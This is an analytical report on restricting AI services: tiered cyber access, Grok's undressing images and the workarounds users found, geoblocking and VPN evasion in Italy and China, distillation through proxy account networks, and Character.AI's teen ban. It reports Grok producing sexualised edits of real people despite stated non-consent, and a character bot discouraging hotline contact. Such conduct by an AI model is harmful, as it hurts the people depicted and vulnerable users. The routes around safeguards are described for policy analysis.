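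Criminals can also steal or borrow an approved account, the danger that O'Brien and colleagues described in their scenario about trusted customers. OpenAI acknowledges on its *Request Daybreak Access* page that its checks won't prevent all misuse. Since September, it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. A thief who has only a stolen password can't get in, but an approved user can still lend the key to someone or work for criminals.

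Separate tiers limit the damage from stolen accounts. If 5,000 people have Blue access, 200 have Red, and criminals obtain 1% of the accounts in each tier, they would have 50 Blue accounts but only two with the most permissive model. This protection weakens as the general models improve, because OpenAI measured Astra's exploit-building results with Blue access. Once Blue includes a Critical model, even one stolen Blue account could be very dangerous.

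The third objection is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. OpenAI writes the criteria, examines the applications and hears the appeals, and it also sells the product. The forum user who objected to the identity checks thought OpenAI was using them to take back something he had paid for. Governments also have views on who should be trusted, and Anthropic angered US officials by adding organisations to its list of Mythos users.

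OpenAI presents "democratized access" as a founding principle of its cyber work, and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that access should reach defenders broadly but increase with trust and validation. That explains the tiers of access, but it doesn't give rejected applicants anyone outside OpenAI to appeal to. Competition may eventually reduce OpenAI's control over who gets access. Its framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than its rival.

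## Grok's image editing: a restriction that left other routes open

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to restrict a use of its chatbot Grok that was far more common than asking Claude to help design a pathogen or needing the exploits that OpenAI reserves for vetted customers. A great many users of X, the social network that xAI owned, were asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to make them appear nearly naked. X announced two restrictions within a week. Both centred on Grok's public account on X, where the images were easiest to see, and people could still make them through other parts of the same service.

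### Three million images in eleven days

Grok's account on X answers requests in public, so anyone could see the pictures it altered. In late December, users began asking it to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and requests multiplied after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

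The most widely quoted estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It judged 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) to be sexualised, and 101 of those to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all the images, these shares give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

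Because the sample is so large, sampling error in the total is only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the classifier, or in judging people's ages, could widen both ranges.

The CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more than its sampling. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. It didn't look at what users had asked for, so the total includes pictures of invented people and isn't a count of victims. But the total also leaves out everything Grok produced in private.

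Two other counts used different definitions and dates, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but each suggests that sexualised pictures made up a large part of the account's output. Conger and her colleagues used software to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Bouchaud (2025) collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

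Other websites had offered such images for years, but on a much smaller scale. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the Grok account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour. Grok also posted its images on X, which many of the victims used, and X was slow to remove them. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X. Even after X deleted a post, the image remained available at its direct web address.

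### Two restrictions and the routes they missed

On 9 January (8 January in The New York Times's account), Grok began telling people without a subscription that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Nolan wrongly reported that the vast majority of users could no longer use the feature. Thubron added "not paywalled" to the headline of *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy* after users found that X had restricted only public requests to the Grok account. Anyone could still edit pictures with a tool built into X. Tech Brew (2026), citing The Verge, reported that people had found such workarounds within hours. The separate Grok app also remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the same of Grok's website.

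On 14 January, X went further and stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also announced geoblocking where such images are illegal, but didn't name the places.

| Route to Grok's image editing | From 9 January | From 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public requests to the Grok account on X | Subscribers only | No edits of real people into revealing clothing |
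| Editing tool built into X's website and app | Open to everyone | Not covered by the block on the Grok account |
| Separate Grok app and website | Open to everyone | Not covered by the block on the Grok account |

Thubron suggested that X was mainly looking for a quick way to keep controversial pictures out of the public feed. That would explain the order in which X acted. The restriction did address part of the harm, because a picture that thousands see can humiliate someone more than one that stays on a stranger's phone. But people who make a picture privately can still send it to the victim's classmates or use it for blackmail.

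### What testers could still get

About a week after the second restriction, Conger and her colleagues found that the Grok account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The private routes allowed much more.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain. They gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

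The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. If it had changed nothing and the two sets of requests were equally difficult, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the test is weak evidence of improvement.

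When Grok didn't comply, the reason was often unclear. Sometimes it gave no answer, returned an error message or produced a picture of somebody else. It called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. Blocking these requests was therefore technically possible for a general-purpose chatbot in January 2026.

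A reporter for The Verge compared the routes by asking Grok to remove clothing from pictures of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok did so for free in its app, on its website and in the chatbot window on X. The website didn't require an account. The test shows that a user could avoid the restriction on the public account without leaving X. It covered only one man's photographs of himself, so it doesn't give a failure rate or show how Grok would have treated pictures of women.

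### Why every route has to be covered

A block on one route reduces abuse only to the extent that blocked users give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of abusive requests go to the Grok account and 20% go to the app and website. A block that stops 95% of requests to the account removes 76% of the total, so 24% still get through. If half of the blocked users then switch to the app, another 38% get through, for a total of 62%. An equally effective block on every route would let only 5% through, because users who switched to the app would meet the same block there.

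In this example, improving the block on the account from 95% to 100% would only reduce leakage from 62% to 60%, because most of it comes from the open routes. A developer in this position should extend a mediocre block to every route before perfecting it on one.

The simplest way to close the other routes is to put the check around the image model itself, so that it covers requests from every app. This was harder for xAI than for a company that bans all sexual images, because Grok's app and website let users generate sexual content in private. xAI would have needed to distinguish pictures of real people from pictures of invented ones. But that is fairly easy to judge when someone uploads a photograph and asks for the clothes to be removed.

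Apple and Google could have stopped new downloads of the X and Grok apps by removing them from their stores, though Grok's website would still have worked. Three US senators asked them to remove the apps until Musk dealt with the problem. Neither company had done so by the time the CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, although both had removed similar "nudifying" apps from other developers.

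Outsiders can't easily tell how many people switched routes. Anyone with access to X's data can count the pictures that the Grok account posts, but only xAI can count the ones its app produces. The fall in public images in January is therefore weak evidence of how many images people were making in total.

The second restriction took little away from legitimate users. People can still brighten a holiday photograph or remove a stranger from the background when Grok refuses to put real people in bikinis. The block would affect a few honest uses, such as a shop showing its swimwear on a model who has agreed. xAI kept developing the feature, and in August it launched a new version with more precise editing for the web and Apple's phones, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026). So keeping the editing tool didn't conflict with blocking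 the abuse on every route. The paywall affected ordinary users more, because it stopped everyone who didn't pay from making public requests, whatever they wanted to edit.

### Did the paywall deter abuse or charge for it?

X's defenders could argue that the paywall ended anonymity. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s Grok App Restricts AI Image Editing Tool After Backlash* (2026) notes that X held the identities and payment details of the subscribers who kept access, so it could trace them more easily if they misused the feature. Musk had said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

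Nolan reported that a spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that X had merely made producing illegal pictures "a premium service". Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), told Nolan that users could give false details and use temporary payment methods. He added that identifying an offender helps only after the picture exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said many of the accounts that had targeted her were already verified. She thought the paywall put the burden on victims, who would have to report each offender to the police.

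Conger and her colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and PiunikaWeb reports that many women celebrated it as a victory. But a charge discourages casual users even if none of them fears being identified, so the drop doesn't show that this fear deterred anyone. People who wanted to stay anonymous could also continue without paying by using the free tools.

Users would also have been deterred only if they faced a realistic prospect of punishment, but many of the pictures showed adults in swimwear, which may not have been illegal where the user lived, and X would have had to act on thousands of reports. The critics were closer to the truth about the paywall as a safeguard, because for five days subscribers could still make the pictures in public and everyone else could make them in private. Requiring identification might have done more good if X had applied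 it to every route and combined it with the block introduced on 14 January.

### Where the demand went after an earlier crackdown

Even a block on every part of Grok would have left many substitutes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on online extremism and abuse, mapped 181 undressing sites that together averaged more than 40 million visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos in 41 days of posts on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people request such material. They attributed more than 42% of the images to one family of open-weight models and about two-thirds of the videos to another, and no company can withdraw those models.

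The best evidence on whether users move elsewhere when a major source closes is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), which studied two events. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known deepfake pornography sites, closed after a service provider cut it off. The paper's data end in September 2025, three months before the flood of images on X, and it did not study Grok's restrictions.

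Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied activity on three other sites: 4chan and two large pornography forums, which they call Websites A and B to avoid sending them visitors. Activity might have been rising anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not have isolated the effect of the events. They instead used the synthetic-control method, which uses data from sections of the same sites that the events should not have affected to estimate what would have happened without them.

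The method compares each section with deepfakes to a weighted average of other pornographic sections, with weights chosen so that the average closely matches the section's weekly activity before the events. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose the best match is 60% of section P and 40% of section Q. If P later gets 1,000 posts in a week and Q gets 500, the method predicts 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800 posts for the deepfake section. If that section actually gets 1,500, the estimated effect for the week is 700 extra posts.

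To check whether such a gap could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had targeted it. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the predictions became after the events. On Website A, the deepfake section ranked first of 27. This would happen by chance one time in 27, which gives a p-value of 0.037.

| Site and section | What was counted | Average weekly difference from prediction | p-value |
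|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose clearly above the prediction in four of the seven comparisons. The researchers also count the 4chan result as significant because the requests board ranked first, but the ranking included only ten sections, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1. They labelled a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board by hand, and 86.1% were requests for deepfake pornography. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends and classmates.

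The increases are too large to have come only from MrDeepfakes users looking for a new site. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and a post may not mean the same thing on both sites, but much of the growth probably came from elsewhere.

That also makes it harder to attribute the increase to the two events. AI tools were improving quickly in 2025, and deepfake sections might have grown faster than other pornography even if Congress had done nothing. A match with past activity can't rule this out. The timing is also unclear, because activity on Website A began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. On Website B, users choose their own labels, so some of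 the changes may reflect different labelling. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the individual events. Their data give much stronger support to the conclusion that the crackdown failed to reduce activity on these sites than to the paper's claim that it caused an increase.

Grok's users may also behave differently from the people in the study, who belonged to specialist forums and had already gone looking for this material. On X, users could request an image by replying to a post, and the number of images rose about fourteenfold in the nine days after a famous person made a joke of it. Many of those users would probably not have searched for an undressing site if Grok had refused. A complete block might therefore have prevented a good deal of abuse, even though determined users had plenty of alternatives.

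### The European ban

The flood of images led to investigations in several countries. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was investigating X as "a matter of the highest priority", and the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Ireland's Data Protection Commission later began a formal inquiry. The European Parliament had called for action against undressing apps in November 2025, before the Grok case, and in March 2026 it added a ban on them to its proposed changes to the AI Act.

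The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Providers may not offer such systems in the EU without "adequate technical safeguards" against this use. Using a system for this purpose is also forbidden. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

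This rule concerns the AI system, so a company would struggle to defend a safeguard that covered only one of several ways to use it. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444, expects that the ban could reach ordinary image generators that lack proper protection if people can predictably get such content from them without significant technical changes. It is less clear whether the ban covers the bikini pictures among the CCDH's 3 million, since they may not show intimate parts or sexual activity. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

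The ban also applies to the substitutes, but enforcement had barely begun when the ban took effect. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed national authorities to enforce the AI Act. The Commission started with the companies that help people find the apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services.

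## Restricting AI by country: Italy and China

X promised to geoblock Grok's image edits wherever such pictures are illegal, which meant it had to work out where each user was. Two other restrictions covered whole services. People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried for years to keep customers in China off their services.

### How a service judges where a user is

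Companies usually start by checking the network (IP) address a request comes from, because every request has one and most addresses can be matched to a country. A VPN (virtual private network) defeats this check by sending the user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the service receives the server's address instead of the user's. The company can respond by blocking addresses known to belong to VPNs, but this also shuts out people in permitted countries who use a VPN for privacy. OpenAI warns on its help pages that its protection system may block such addresses, according to Минфин's *Владельцы платных подписок ChatGPT теряют доступ к аккаунтам* (2026).

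Other checks concern the account or the customer behind it. For example, heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese* reports that OpenAI blocks accounts when payment comes from an unsupported area, even if the requests come from somewhere else.

| Check | What it indicates | How someone in a blocked place can pass | Who may lose access by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection reaches the open internet | A VPN or a rented server abroad | A VPN user in a permitted country |
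| Phone number | Which country issued the number | A foreign or borrowed number | An emigrant who kept an old number |
| Payment details | Where the bank or card company is | A foreign card, or a reseller who pays | An expatriate with a card from home |
| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | An employee's personal account | Staff of a foreign-owned firm who pose no danger |

Combining several checks helps less than one might expect. If three checks each missed 20% of blocked users independently, only 0.8% would pass all three. But a reseller can supply a foreign address, phone number and card together, which lets its customers pass every check. None of these checks establishes nationality, which is why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners in June 2026.

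### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the block on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing people's data to train its models, and no filter to check that users were over 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023). The regulator wanted changes to the service rather than a permanent ban, and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its demands (The Hacker News, 2023). OpenAI restored access on 28 April.

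By then OpenAI had published a page explaining to users and non-users what personal data it trained ChatGPT on. Lewis Silkin (2023) describes this page as one of several improvements in transparency. OpenAI had also added an opt-out form and put its privacy policy where people could read it before signing up. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, so people in countries that had never lost ChatGPT also benefited. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that the investigation continued as part of a European task force.

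Italians who did not evade the block could not use ChatGPT for those four weeks. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot as a substitute because the order did not affect it, even though it ran on OpenAI's technology.

### What happened to programmers' work

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, treated the block as a natural experiment, since programmers in Italy had suddenly lost a tool that similar programmers in nearby countries still had. The economists compared the two groups on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public change.

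Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose 23% of Italian users and 25% of foreign users publish some work on an average day before the block, and 24% and 28% do so afterwards. The Italian figure rises by one percentage point and the foreign figure by three, so the estimated effect of the block is a fall of two points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the block.

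Within three weeks, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. They had studied about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. The drop appeared in only one measure, the chance that a user published a release (a version of a program ready for others to download), and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The sample had roughly 960 such users in Italy, so the 50% drop means about a dozen fewer people published a release each day. Given the standard error, the true drop could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

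A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users. They added Spain to the comparison group and compared 27–30 March with 3–6 April. This time they found no clear effect on overall output, but Italian users closed fewer issues (the bug reports and tasks listed for a project).

They also split the users by account age. The table gives the estimated effects over the four working days, in percentage points.

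| GitHub users in Italy | Publishing any work that day | Closing an issue | Having suggested edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Joined in 2017 or later | +1.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Joined before 2017 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

Users with newer accounts seem to have done better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10% more likely than expected to publish work, and then the effect shrank. Experienced users' output hardly changed, except for the issues they left open. Most of these estimates are uncertain. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for testing many outcomes, the rise in accepted edits among newer users was the only result in the table that remained significant at the 5% level.

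They attribute the result to ChatGPT giving faulty code to people who couldn't easily spot the faults. They cite an earlier test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But they concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction, and a new GitHub account can belong to an experienced programmer.

The economists also couldn't tell who had been using ChatGPT, so non-users dilute every estimate. If a fifth of the Italians used it, and losing it cut those users' chance of publishing work from 23% to 19%, the average would fall by 0.8 percentage points. The study could not have ruled out a fall of that size.

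This evidence all comes from spring 2023, when the chatbot was four months old. Models now write far better code, and many developers hand them whole tasks. A sudden block would probably hurt programmers more today and be less likely to benefit beginners.

### Did Italians get round the block?

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs that people were evading the block by comparing Italy with predictions based on other EU countries, a method related to the one Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro applied to deepfake forums. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than predicted on an index from 0 to 100. They averaged 21 points higher over the whole working week. Google scales the index separately for each country, so it shows a burst of interest but not how many people searched.

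They also examined Tor, a free network that hides users' addresses by relaying their traffic through several computers. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but use of Tor bridges rose by about 9%. Bridges are entry points left off the public list, which makes them harder to block.

These figures make it likely that some people got back to ChatGPT within days, but they don't show how many. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on actual VPN use. VPN searches fell back over the next three days, which could mean that people had found a working VPN or that they had given up. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so most evasion may have happened at home.

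### OpenAI closes the API to China

The restriction in China had no end date. ChatGPT had been unavailable there almost from the start, but Chinese developers could use OpenAI's models through the API until July 2024. In *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China*, Brandom (2024) considered this access more important than the chatbot because it powered software for jobs such as filling out forms and finding problems in companies' data.

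China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries. Developers there reached the API through proxies and servers abroad, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*, and OpenAI had enforced its limits only lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. On 24 June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers whose traffic came from unsupported regions to say it would take further measures to block that traffic from 9 July. The change also applied to Hong Kong and Macao, which were not among the 188 supported countries and regions, according to Yicai Global's *US OpenAI to block access to its AI tools in China*. OpenAI confirmed the plan, but what had prompted it was unclear, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

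At least one developer who wanted to obey the warning couldn't tell which of his API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) had produced the forbidden traffic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. He used several keys for different projects.

Chinese AI companies immediately tried to win over the affected customers. Baidu offered former OpenAI users 50 million free tokens, plus more to match their remaining OpenAI credit. Alibaba and Zhipu also urged developers to switch. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* called the effort a "relocation plan". *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* (Zhang, 2024), published in the state newspaper China Daily, predicted that start-ups built on OpenAI's models might suffer but that the pressure could make domestic companies more innovative.

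### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic did not sell to customers in China either, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this by barring any organisation subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to build competing models.

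The announcement has no rule for counting indirect stakes. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore firm that owns 60% of a German one, multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company only 36% of the German firm, but it controls that firm through the two majority stakes. The announcement's broader wording about control would probably cover the German firm anyway. Tracing ownership and control for every customer takes far more work than looking up a network address.

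The rule also cost Anthropic legitimate business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions and described the rule as the first public ownership-based block by a major American AI company. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

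### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

Five months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of still gaining access to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collecting more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on its answers.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
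| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic says the companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer might also produce. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt.

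Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

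None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic's attributions deserve some caution because it did not publish the underlying records, competes with these companies, and uses the episode to argue for export controls. The number of accounts is harder to dismiss because Anthropic can count them directly, and it is a minimum because it excludes any accounts Anthropic missed.

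### Tighter checks since then

*Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (Free Press Journal, July 2026) relayed a Financial Times investigation into how some large companies reached Claude without false accounts. The payments company Ant gave its staff corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through VPNs. Others went through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law, so the companies risked little more than losing their accounts.

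Anthropic had by then accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of an even larger campaign, with tens of millions of exchanges. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also reported that the company was stepping up detection. It now checks signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and reportedly asks for government identification from accounts it finds suspicious. Users can easily change their time zone, but those who rely on a VPN may not think to do so.

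In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a wave of bans followed in Hong Kong, where people commonly use Claude through Singapore addresses and foreign payment details. Anthropic had announced no new policy on VPNs and did not say how many accounts it had banned. Users soon began exchanging advice on avoiding bans.

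ChatGPT subscribers made similar complaints in November. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) describes a customer on the $200-a-month plan who lost his account without warning and suspected his VPN was the reason, and another who said OpenAI had rejected his appeals within minutes. OpenAI had not explained the bans, and nothing confirmed that VPNs were the cause. If they were, some of the banned users may have been in countries where OpenAI does offer the service, and they lost both their access and their saved conversations.

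### Evading the block or switching models

The two cases suggest that individuals got round a temporary block within days, while companies facing a lasting one also turned to domestic models. The evidence for Italy consists of searches and a modest rise in Tor use, but the contrast is plausible. A VPN costs little and takes minutes to set up, whereas a company would have little reason to rebuild a product around another model because of a four-week block.

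In China, there is good evidence that developers evaded OpenAI's block but weak evidence that they switched to domestic models. Baidu's offer of free tokens shows that it expected demand, but not how many developers accepted. More than 200 Chinese companies had already built language models by June 2024, according to heise online, so domestic models were spreading before OpenAI tightened its block. RTÉ credits the absence of American products with spurring the growth of domestic ones, but that absence dates from ChatGPT's launch, and the Chinese government had also banned the chatbot. Isolating the effect of the 2024 cut-off would require data on how much former OpenAI customers spent with Chinese providers before and after 9 July.

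The cases also don't separate individuals from companies very well. People in Hong Kong have faced a lasting block and still rely on VPNs, while ByteDance's engineers evaded theirs as individuals but at the company's expense. The countries also differed in the alternatives available. Italians had few comparable chatbots in April 2023, while by mid-2026 Chinese models were good enough that American companies, which faced no block, were choosing them on price.

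If Anthropic's account is right, Chinese companies were also using the blocked model to improve domestic ones. That makes leakage more serious than it was in Italy, where people who evaded the block only got some help from a chatbot. Anthropic can close 24,000 accounts, but that doesn't undo the improvements already made to other companies' models.

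## Switching a function off for one group or a few days: Character.AI and China's exam week

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, restricted its users by age instead of by country. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18 but kept it for adults. In June of that year, several competing Chinese chatbots had withdrawn a function from all their users, but only during the national university entrance exam. Most of the obvious alternatives therefore also refused to help people cheat in the exam, whereas teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI could immediately switch to another company's chatbot.

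### Why Character.AI gave up on filtering

Character.AI's users design characters, some based on films or celebrities, and publish them for others to talk to. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Four more parents sued later, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. Shortly after Garcia's suit, reporters at the news site Futurism found many Character.AI characters devoted to suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that one of them discouraged the reporters from contacting a real suicide hotline.

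Character.AI tried narrower restrictions first. According to Dataconomy (2025), it filtered the characters that minors could see, restricted romantic dialogue, told users how long they had been on the platform and gave parents a monitoring tool. Dataconomy adds that use by under-18s had already declined noticeably.

When it announced the ban on 29 October 2025, Character.AI cited regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Better filters could not address that concern. A safety classifier can judge whether a message encourages self-harm, but it is much less useful if the danger is that a lonely 14-year-old spends every evening with a character who is always available, because each message may be harmless. Removing open-ended chat for minors avoids the need to recognise dangerous messages,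 but the company then has to work out which users are minors.

### From two hours a day to none

Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company set 25 November as the deadline for the ban. Until then, minors could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower as the date approached.

The first limit was generous. A year later, active users averaged 120 minutes a day on the platform, according to a court filing by US states described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). If minors in 2025 behaved like these users, the cap at first affected only those who chatted more than average. *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience*, from the news aggregator Particle, mentions brief grace periods for some heavy users, who had the most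 to lose from a sudden cut-off.

On 25 November the company gave minors a new format called Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to choose-your-own-adventure apps. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the AI generate one, and then makes choices as the AI tells the story. Minors could still generate images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. But they could no longer talk freely with the characters, which is presumably what most of them had come to do.

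### How the company checked age

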